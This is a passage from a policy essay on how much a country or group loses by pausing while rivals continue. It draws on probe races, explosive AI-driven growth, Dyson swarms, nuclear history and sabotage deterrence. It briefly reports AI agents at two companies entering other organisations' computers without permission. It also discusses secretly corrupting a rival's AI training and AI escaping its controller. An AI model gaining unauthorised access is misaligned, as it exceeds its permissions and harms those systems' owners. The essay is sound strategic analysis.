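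The time that a faster probe can save is limited. Over a million light years, light would beat a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed by only about 10,100 years, and raising the probe's speed to 99.5 per cent already saves about half of that. Very fast probes also heat up as they pass through the thin gas between the stars. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, although a long thin probe could go faster. He calculates that the resources needed to reach even extreme speeds are small compared with the region that the probes could then settle.

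The same facts determine whether someone who starts late can catch up. If a rival leaves at speed *v*₁, and a second group leaves *d* years later at a higher speed *v*₂, the second group reaches a target at distance *L* first when

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

with speeds in fractions of light speed and distances in light years. Suppose the rival travels at 99 per cent of light speed, and the group that paused later travels at 99.5 per cent.

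| Length of the pause | Distance within which the rival arrives first |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 200 light years |
| 100 years | about 20,000 light years |
| 1,000 years | about 200,000 light years |
| 10,000 years | about 2 million light years |

After a 1,000-year pause, the group that waited would lose the whole Milky Way, but it could still be first to nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. For each year of the pause, even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light would have to travel at least about 99 light years to overtake the rival, so the group could not reach the nearest targets first.

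The table is reassuring about distant galaxies only if the group that paused ends up with faster probes. A rival that continued its research could send an equally fast second wave sooner. If both have reached the same top speed, a one-year pause loses every target the rival aims at, near or far. Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology stops improving, since a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay over a billion light years. He adds that this would suit the richer group, so a poorer one might prefer to launch early and in secret. A group that pauses launches, even alone, therefore loses fairly little while probes are still getting better, but an enormous amount once they have stopped improving.

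A group that reaches a galaxy second could also still claim most of its stars. A single probe that lands near the middle of a galaxy 100,000 light years across needs at least 50,000 years to spread to the edge. A group that started 10,000 years later but aimed a separate probe at each star could reach most of them first. Sandberg's figures suggest that one solar system's mass, perfectly converted into energy, could power enough probes for every star in the reachable universe. But the rival could also send a probe to each star, so a group that had paused would be relying on its rival to have planned badly.

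Nearby resources are also at risk because whoever takes them can use them to win the distant ones. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years by the direct route, but can arrive in 214 years if it first gathers resources from the stars around it. The richer group loses because it left those stars unclaimed, as a group that paused would. The nearest resource is the Sun's energy. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever first starts building a Dyson swarm to capture it would have a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless someone had already gained one through AI.

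When two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, Sandberg expects the richer one to take every target it wants by sending the same probes as its rival, but slightly faster. A power that paused only its launches and kept its economy and research going might still be richer when the pause ended. If it had also stopped growing, it could lose even the galaxies that nobody had yet launched probes toward.

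## One country pauses while other economies grow explosively

If a large country stopped growing today, its rivals would pull ahead slowly, because economies have usually taken about 30 years to double. After transformative AI, they might pull ahead much faster. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He focuses mainly on countries that try to get ahead, but most of his argument also applies to a country that chooses to fall behind.

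### Why growth might keep speeding up

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal exponential growth. In superexponential growth, the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and a small lead can become an enormous one.

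Davidson expects explosive growth once AI and robots can do all human work. At present, a country can spend its output on more machines but not on more workers, so extra machines eventually have nobody to run them. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, the country can use its output to add labour, which then produces more output. This loop alone would make growth fast but steady. If the extra labour also improves technology, each generation of machines takes less time to build the next, and growth keeps accelerating.

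To illustrate this, Davidson uses the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate is always *k* times its size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If *k* is 0.02, an economy of size 1 begins by growing at 2 per cent a year, and an economy of size 0.5 begins at 1 per cent.

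| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 to 1 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 to 1 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 51 to 1 |

The formula must fail eventually, because it makes the larger economy infinite in year 50. But Davidson's argument only requires output to double every couple of years before growth reaches a limit. Suppose one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, it is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once economies double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

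A country that pauses falls behind in the same way. Suppose two economies both start at size 1 on Davidson's curve, and one doesn't grow for the first ten years. When it starts growing again, its rival is only 1.25 times as large. By year 45 the rival is three times as large, and by year 49 it is 11 times as large. A pause that creates a small gap while growth is slow can therefore leave a country far behind decades later, unless it finds some way to make up the lost time.

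### What a pause would cost at different speeds

The calculation is simpler if the rival grows at a constant rate. Suppose two economies are the same size, and one stops growing for *d* years while the other doubles every *T* years. The one that stopped then has 1/(1 + 2^(*d*/*T*)) of their combined output.

| Rival's growth | Share left after a one-year pause | Share left after a five-year pause |
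|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 49% | 46% |
| 10 per cent a year | 48% | 38% |
| 30 per cent a year | 43% | 21% |
| Doubling every year | 33% | 3% |
| Doubling every month | 0.02% | practically nothing |

Davidson estimates that soon after AI can do all human work, physical capital such as factories and robots might double about once a year. He thinks it could plausibly double in weeks at the limits of technology. Even a partial pause would then leave a country far behind. If two countries started with equal output and one kept doubling yearly while the other slowed to a doubling every two years, the slower country would have 15 per cent of their combined output after five years.

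The people of the pausing country would be no poorer than when the pause began. They would lose out only where countries compete, for instance in building weapons, buying scarce materials or claiming things that nobody owns. If they already lived in the comfort that transformative AI might bring, many might not mind having a small share of the world economy, provided other countries left them alone.

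A country that is far ahead can pause for a while without being overtaken. If it has 80 per cent of the combined output and its rival doubles every year, it can stop growing for two years before the rival catches up. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests that the United States could build up a large lead in AI and then use it to slow down at the crucial time. But a government that had worked hard for such a lead might be reluctant to give it up for moral philosophy, and its rivals would have to trust it while it built the lead.

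MacAskill describes slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, since one side could speed up to try to overtake the other before anyone notices. But he is fairly hopeful, because leaders who are already powerful have little to gain from an economy that doubles every six months and might drive them from power. Rapid industrial growth is also hard to hide, so each side could respond to what the other does. For example, a country could offer to limit how many power stations it builds each year, and keep to that limit only if its rival did the same.

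Whether a country can safely make such an offer depends on how quickly it can tell that its rival is cheating. A country that stopped for a month and then found that its rival had carried on would still have 49 per cent of their combined output if economies doubled yearly, but only 33 per cent if they doubled monthly. With monthly doublings, a government that took several months to inspect its rival's factories and reach a decision would lose most of its share.

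### How fast economies are likely to grow

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* defines explosive growth as world growth of 30 per cent a year, about ten times the historical rate. It calls two well-known reports on the possibility of such growth, one by Davidson, useful thought experiments with limited methods.

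One reason to doubt that growth would be explosive is that a few tasks that machines cannot do may hold back everything else. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses a standard model of this. If machines do a fraction *f* of all tasks and the number of workers stays the same, ten times as many machines produce 10^*f* times as much output. That is about 2.5 times as much when *f* is 0.4, and about eight times as much when *f* is 0.9. Output rises tenfold only when *f* reaches 1, and until then each additional machine adds less output than the last. Some tasks may stay with people for good, because the law requires it or customers prefer a human.

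The review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if research were not automated, because machines could make more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect. Trammell (2025) thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 per cent a year, roughly the fastest rate that any country has sustained while catching up with richer ones.

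Forecasts for the next few years are much lower. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by then. The scenarios illustrate what different AI capabilities would imply, so they are weak evidence about which will come true. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) puts the usual range among mainstream economists at 0.1 to 1.5 extra percentage points a year, while people inside the AI industry talk of growth above 10 per cent. A country that gave up 1.5 points of annual growth for five years would end up only about 7 per cent poorer than it otherwise would have been.

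Competition through growth is a weak objection to pausing if the mainstream economists are also right about the years after transformative AI. But their forecasts are mostly for a world where people still do much of the work. The long reflection would probably begin later, when machines might be doing nearly all of it, and the theoretical case for very fast growth is strongest under those conditions. A government deciding then whether to pause could also see how fast its rivals were growing, which should be more informative than any forecast made now.

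### Trade, suppliers and precedents

Davidson's simplest model assumes each country produces everything for itself, but countries that trade freely grow together, like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could keep trading and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then refuse to trade, or accept only deals that preserved its lead.

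He thinks AI could take a single country past this threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce more than 70 per cent of the total. The same increase in China's ratio would give it two thirds. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half.

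A country that stops growing has to worry about much smaller rivals than this, because the threshold assumes that everyone else is growing too. If a country with 25 per cent of world output stood still, a country with 5 per cent whose output doubled every year would overtake it in less than two and a half years. An agreement between the two largest powers might therefore not protect either of them for long.

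The rival might be a company rather than a country. Davidson considers an AI company that has a temporary monopoly on the best systems and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would own more than everyone else combined after nine months. He thinks this is unlikely because governments would have strong reasons to intervene, but he came to see it as more plausible after discussing it with readers. A government that paused its own projects but let companies continue might fall behind a company within its own borders.

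Trade could also reduce the loss from pausing. A country that halted its own AI development could still sell raw materials to growing countries, tax foreign companies that built factories there, and own shares in businesses abroad. Its citizens might become much richer during the pause. But they would depend on foreign governments to honour their property rights, and their investments would give them little say over how those governments used AI.

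Davidson does not think dependence on trade would stop a country that wanted to dominate. No country can make everything it needs. Computer chips, for example, depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on many other specialised suppliers. A sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level everywhere. But the country could separate from its trading partners gradually, and it would recover from even a threefold fall in about 19 months if its output was doubling every year, or in 11 days if it was doubling every week.

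A few countries have more influence over a pause than their size suggests. MacAskill expects Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to have substantial bargaining power early on, because chips will limit further progress in AI and chip factories are slow to build. If the Netherlands paused alone and only stopped using advanced AI, it would fall behind like any other country, but if it also stopped ASML from selling its chipmaking machines, its rivals would have to slow down for a while too. In a discussion of his essay, Davidson estimated that working around ASML would take many months, even with AI far better than people.

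Finally, a group that outgrows the rest might worry about setting a precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. Davidson doesn't find this very reassuring, because a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a government can prevent part of its own country from breaking away. The argument is weaker still when a country has paused voluntarily, because its rivals don't have to exclude anyone or break any rule, and carrying on as before hardly sets a precedent.

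### Copying the leader

Technological diffusion is the spread of inventions from the leader to others by trade, copying, leaks or theft. Davidson thinks this is the most serious problem for his argument, and it is the best hope for a country that has paused. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States while they were catching up. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods.

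Diffusion might be even harder to stop after transformative AI. Suppose that American companies have the best AI. It is most useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI might therefore teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build the next generation there. The American government could forbid this, but American companies would lose a lot of money. Davidson thinks that preventing this spread would take a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power, or by the United States and its allies if they extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. If he is right, a country that paused would catch up more easily with a leader that was its ally.

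The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed with him about the speed of copying. Human engineers need months or years to take a new product apart, work out how to make it and set up production. If the leader is progressing at 100 times the usual speed, a six-month delay equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and the copy is obsolete before anyone can sell it. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks, because no human researchers would be left to talk to spies or take jobs with competitors.

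Davidson answered that if AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying at least as much, since someone with a finished product to study has more clues than its inventor had. But he was assuming that the followers would have powerful AI of their own or could buy it, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader would have it for some months. Davidson accepted that AI six months behind might be too weak to keep up while software was improving explosively. But he thought software progress would eventually slow, and others would then have AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. Kokotajlo expected the leader to own more than half of the world's useful physical capital by then, and to cut the others off.

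Which argument applies to a pausing country depends on what it has agreed to give up. If it stops developing AI but keeps buying the latest systems from abroad, Davidson's argument applies, and it has a reasonable chance of catching up. If it refuses to use newer systems at all, its AI will be two years old at the end of a two-year pause, and Kokotajlo's argument applies. Copying can also help more if the pause comes early, because a country that loses five years while growth is still at 3 per cent may be able to recover them before growth accelerates.

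Poorer countries have caught up quickly in some cases and very slowly in others. According to Coefficient Giving, income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, two centuries after the inventions that widened the gap. Poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively countries use new technologies has been widening. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

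In Latham-Proença's model, poor countries automate along the same path as rich ones, some years later. The delay depends on how much higher their ratio of machine costs to wages is. If the ratio is ten times higher and the cost of machines halves every three years, machines become worthwhile about ten years later. In his central scenario, full automation takes 15 years to arrive in the richest economies and raises their growth to 18 per cent a year. A ten-year delay then leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

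These countries keep growing at their ordinary rate during the delay, so the scenario resembles a pause on AI more than a halt to all growth. Unlike them, a rich country that paused AI for ten years would already have the electricity supply, skilled managers and high wages that make automation profitable, so it might catch up faster once it restarted. But the scenario assumes that robots can do most physical work, and Latham-Proença accepts that the gap would matter much less if they cannot.

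### Why the loss might be temporary

If the leading country stays on Earth, its economy eventually stops growing, because there is a limit to what technology can do with a fixed supply of energy and materials. Davidson points out that other countries would then catch up, however far behind they had fallen.

A country that pauses could recover quickly. Suppose two countries have equal resources and follow the same growth path, but one pauses for five years. If output doubles every year, the country that paused will have only 3 per cent of their combined output when its rival reaches the limit to growth. Five years later it reaches the same limit, and its share returns to half. A few years as the smaller economy would hardly matter over the long future.

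This assumes that the leading country leaves the pausing country alone during those years. The policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy doubted that economic size alone would let one country dominate the rest. He argued that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably eventually develop the technology to disable those weapons. Nuclear weapons might therefore protect a country more reliably during a short pause than during a long one.

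Davidson's second argument is that the leader could make its lead permanent by using it to take unowned resources, mostly in space. When growth stopped, each country's output would depend on how much energy and material it controlled. The country that had paused would have no more than it started with, so catching up in technology would help it little.

### Who would get the Sun's energy

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that captured the rest could have a billion times as much energy as the whole planet receives, if it could find enough material to build the collectors. Increasing output a billionfold takes about 30 doublings, which would take 30 years if output doubled every year, or two and a half years if it doubled every month.

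If countries agreed not to expand into space, growth would stop about 30 doublings sooner, and a country that had paused could catch up on Earth before anyone had taken anything irreplaceable. MacAskill suggests temporary agreements of this kind as one way to limit an industrial explosion. They would make pausing much safer for a country considering it, though a country already far behind would have little power to enforce them.

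Without such an agreement, countries could take very unequal shares of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output would get more than about 60 per cent of it. The other countries would have every reason to insist on their 40 per cent, since a rival with the whole solar system could dominate them. If they succeeded, expansion into space would preserve existing inequality without increasing it. But Davidson thinks the larger country might persuade them not to resist by promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth, or might gain an advantage by going first.

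A head start is one way the larger country could take more than its share. Suppose industry in space doubles every year, each side begins with capacity proportional to its economy, and both keep expanding until they have captured all the sunlight.

| When the two sides start | Share of the 60 per cent economy |
|---|---|
| At the same time | 60% |
| The larger economy two years earlier | 86% |
| The larger economy six years earlier | about 99% |
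| The larger economy five years later | 4.5% |

In this model, a head start of a few doublings matters more than the original sizes of the economies. If the larger country pauses for five years and its rival does not, the larger country ends up with less than a twentieth of the Sun's energy, and it can't recover the rest by improving its technology. The model assumes that countries can send up factories in proportion to their whole economies, but in practice a country with a small economy and an excellent space industry might start with more capacity than one with a larger economy.

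Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, places this contest in a sequence of three stages. One actor might first gain control of Earth's resources through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone might gain control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the competition moves to the stars, where a single winner is much less likely. Stone guesses there is about a 70 per cent chance that the first stage will determine the long-term future, about a 30 per cent chance that the second will, and almost no chance that the third will.

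Stone expects starting early to be decisive in the second stage, because a swarm of solar collectors powers its own growth. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart, 99 per cent of the material comes in the last four of 31 years, so for most of that time the leader would not look far ahead. Stone estimates that someone who started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much as the leader had to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. The leader could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. It might pass the project off as asteroid mining for a while, although Stone gives only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone could manage this.

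One reader replied that once economies are growing this fast, waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century, and nobody with the technology would do it. Another thought that present-day space companies were far from able to build any of this. Davidson suspected that so much growth was still possible on Earth that somebody would dominate the world before going to space. The second stage would then add little, and a pause in growth would be the main danger. If Stone's second stage is the decisive one, a country could safely let its economy fall somewhat behind on Earth, as long as it did not also let its rivals start first in space.

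A first mover could make catching up impossible if it left Earth and then stopped anyone from following. Moorhouse's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Forethought, 2025) examines one way to do this, which is to fill the orbits around Earth with sand or ball bearings that would hit later rockets at enormous speed. He estimates that about a million tons of debris, in the worst possible sizes and positions, would make launches with today's unprotected rockets unworkable. The human-made objects now in orbit weigh nearly 15,000 tons in total.

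He concludes that the plan would probably fail. Rockets pass through the dangerous region in only minutes, and better shielding would protect them without adding too much weight. Launching thousands of tons of debris quickly or secretly would be difficult, and the attacker would have to keep replacing the smaller pieces because they would soon fall back to Earth. The debris would be much more effective at destroying satellites, including those that governments use to verify compliance with arms control agreements.

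In a shorter version, Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse adds that there may be much better ways to stop launches than debris. Armed forces have probably studied how to destroy nuclear missiles in the first minutes of flight, and a weapon capable of that could presumably also shoot down a rocket carrying the first parts of a rival's Dyson swarm.

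## Nuclear weapons: the American monopoly and the test moratorium, 1945–1961

A country that falls behind economically can catch up only if its rivals leave it alone in the meantime. For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and could have attacked any rival without fear of nuclear retaliation. It offered to give the weapons up under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1958, when both countries had hydrogen bombs, they agreed without a treaty to stop testing them, and the pause lasted almost three years.

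### Who would disarm first

American officials did not expect their monopoly to last. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, two senior science advisers warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. In March 1946, consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement broke down.

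Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, turned this proposal into an official offer on 14 June 1946. His main addition was punishment for violators. The UN Charter let five powers, including the Soviet Union, veto any penalty, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations. In the speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

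Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls and survey every country's uranium | Ban the making, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States disposes of them once the controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
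| Penalties | The UN punishes violators, and nobody has a veto | Each country sets penalties in its own law, and the veto stays |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway and kept both their bombs and the new information about their rival. The Soviet Union also had little reason to trust a vote. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, most members of the UN General Assembly were closer to the United States.

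The Americans were just as afraid of Gromyko's plan. They were rapidly bringing their soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and they relied on the bomb to make up the difference. Gromyko wanted them to destroy their bombs first and discuss how to verify the ban afterwards. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, adds that they feared another country would build bombs in secret. Disarming in stages could not fully solve this problem, because a country cannot take back a secret once a rival knows it, and replacing destroyed bombs takes time.

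Perhaps neither government wanted an agreement by then. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, based on documents from Stalin's archive, quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given up on having his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946, and that both sides kept talking mainly for propaganda. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

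The episode is therefore weak evidence about what happens when rivals sincerely want a pause. It better supports the conclusion that a government can avoid a pause without openly opposing it, by insisting that the other side go first.

### What a four-year lead achieved

Both countries continued their bomb programmes during the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of bombs, all of them American until 1949, rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. From 1949 to 1959, the number doubled about every 18 months on average. Soviet scientists, helped by spies at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, exploded their first bomb in August 1949. This surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, although it came within five years of the science advisers' warning. The United States then developed the much more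 powerful hydrogen bomb and tested it in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955.

The monopoly never became a decisive strategic advantage. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, at first took a hard line but became more willing to cooperate when he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. The United States had so few bombs that it probably could not have stopped the Soviet programme without a long and terrible war. A country four years behind in 1945 could still catch up, though the Soviet Union did so by rushing its programme.

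A unilateral American pause would probably not have slowed the Soviet bomb program. In October 1946, a Soviet diplomat told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that stopping bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. If he was right, a United States that stopped production with fewer than 20 bombs would have received nothing in return and lost its lead within a few years of the first Soviet test.

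### Thirty-four months without tests

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing. The short history *Limited Test Ban Treaty* describes this as a first step towards a treaty. The last American test before the pause was on 30 October. The pause was much easier to start than Baruch's plan would have been, because each side could keep its hydrogen bombs and neither had to let inspectors in or reveal where its uranium was.

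The treaty negotiations in Geneva went badly. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that in 1961 the Soviet Union still wanted a veto over any inspection, while American officials worried that it was already testing in secret. Some Americans also wanted to resume testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to allow tests of small battlefield weapons, and a Gallup poll in July 1961 found the American public in favour of testing by two to one. France, which was not part of the moratorium, had tested its first bomb in February 1960.

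The Soviet Union used the moratorium to prepare for new tests. At a meeting recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, an American official, Scoville, estimated that Soviet scientists had been working hard on new designs since 1958. He thought they had probably started organising the tests in the spring of 1961 and had begun the heavy build-up at the northern test site only in July.

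On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it carried out 31 in three months, including a 58-megaton explosion, the largest in history. The news digest *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, blamed Western governments, which he claimed were threatening war over his proposed peace treaty with Germany. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, but Khrushchev refused. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. The United States did not resume testing in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union.

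American officials agreed that the Soviet Union had improved its usable stockpile, although they could not tell whether its battlefield weapons were better. But the United States still had thousands of bombs, and 31 tests could hardly have enabled the Soviet Union to destroy them all in a surprise attack. Much of the Soviet advantage came from being ready to test as soon as the pause ended. A pause on launching space probes would have the same weakness if countries could keep building them, since one country might have thousands ready when it decided to launch.

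The moratorium's collapse also made another one less likely. The State Department's *October 1961* shows that Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed any return to a moratorium without controls that month. The agreement that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which caused the radioactive fallout that alarmed the public and which outsiders could usually detect. The three governments could still test underground, where small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so they gave up less and needed to trust each other less than under a full ban. More than a hundred other countries later signed, though France did not.

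### When falling behind becomes fatal

Economic losses from a pause usually grow gradually, but military losses can come suddenly. A country with no nuclear weapons is at the mercy of one that has them, but once it can retaliate even after a surprise attack, doubling its arsenal makes it little safer. This may help explain why a pause was so much harder to arrange in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb, than in 1958. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the value of nuclear weapons levels off in this way, and they see no obvious point at which the military value of AI would.

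*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of a nuclear standoff. Let *V* be the value of victory, π the chance that a surprise attack destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A government that waits keeps what it has, which counts as zero. Attacking is therefore better when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0, or *V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

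If retaliation would do 100 units of damage and the attack itself costs one, victory has to be worth this much:

| Chance that a surprise attack works | Value of victory needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | about 12 |
| 99% | about 2 |

The protection that nuclear weapons give a paused country could disappear quickly if its rival learned to find its submarines and shoot down its missiles. Even a rival with no wish for conquest might attack out of fear of what the country will do when the pause ends.

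*Strategic Preemption* argues that waiting is much more dangerous in a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. If the leader's AI obeys it, the leader dominates everyone else and no one can retaliate, and if the AI doesn't, the country that waited shares in the disaster. The paper's model assumes this domination, but other writers doubt that it would be so easy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a country seeking a decisive strategic advantage would need several difficult technologies to work at once to make retaliation bearable. It adds that governments might start a war to prevent such an advantage without knowing whether it is possible. A leading country could reduce that danger by pausing, provided its rivals could see that it had stopped.

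Because of these thresholds, verification has to be fast. Baruch thought other countries would have at most a year to discover cheating and respond. In 1961 the Americans did not respond in kind for months, and they survived the delay because the Soviets could not gain a decisive lead. A government that paused AI might have much less time if its rival's AI was improving its own successors.

### Threatening to sabotage whoever races ahead

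In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose using countries' fear of a rival's decisive lead in AI to prevent anyone from gaining one. If a country seems about to dominate the world with superintelligence, or to lose control of it, others can threaten to wreck the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its AI's training or physically damaging its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

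*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence, summarises the original argument as a prediction that great powers would threaten sabotage anyway and a proposal for making those threats more stable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes in *Refining MAIM* that each country would also limit its own AI development. If the threats worked, the result would resemble a coordinated pause without a treaty.

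Critics doubt that the proposal would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at the policy institute RAND, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable, since deterrence would slow both sides, but it predicts a delay rather than a permanent halt. It also warns that if AI projects became hard to sabotage by other means, only missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

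The payoffs from the earlier assurance game show when a government would have reason to carry out its threat of sabotage. Suppose waiting alone while a rival races is worth 0. Successful sabotage would stop the rival and be worth 3, a little less than the 4 from both waiting peacefully, while a failed attempt would start a war worth −10. If *s* is the chance of success, sabotage is worth 3*s* − 10(1 − *s*), which is above zero only when *s* is more than about 77 per cent. Below that, the government would do better to accept falling behind, and its rival would know this. But if waiting alone is also a disaster worth −10, even a small chance of success makes sabotage the better choice, so the threat is much easier to believe.

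Sabotage is therefore most useful to a paused country when its rival makes a sudden and obvious attempt to dominate the world. It is much less useful against a rival whose economy slowly outgrows its own, because no single year's growth would justify a war. A careful rival could get far ahead through many small steps, none alarming enough to provoke an attack.

The threat would also weaken during a long pause. The rival could use better AI to protect its computers, hide its data centres and find spies, while the paused country's methods of attack became outdated. To keep the threat believable, the paused country would have to exempt much of its military and intelligence research, and its rivals might reasonably suspect that it had not paused at all. A government that had stopped because it was unsure of its moral judgement might also seem unlikely to risk a nuclear war.

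*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If superintelligence already existed when the long reflection began, a country without up-to-date systems could not know which of its threats still worked. Sabotage might protect a powerful country during a short pause before superintelligence existed. After that, the country would probably need an agreement that also limited its rivals' AI, and a way to verify their compliance.

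## The AI training pauses of 2026

In 2026 some of the leading AI companies had to decide whether to stop work while their rivals carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training after their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computers without permission. The pauses mostly lasted a few weeks and were meant to fix safety problems, not to work out what is valuable. Neither company had built transformative AI, although Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested its newest model might count as artificial general intelligence. The pauses are therefore evidence about when and for how long competitors will wait, but only indirect evidence about a long reflection.

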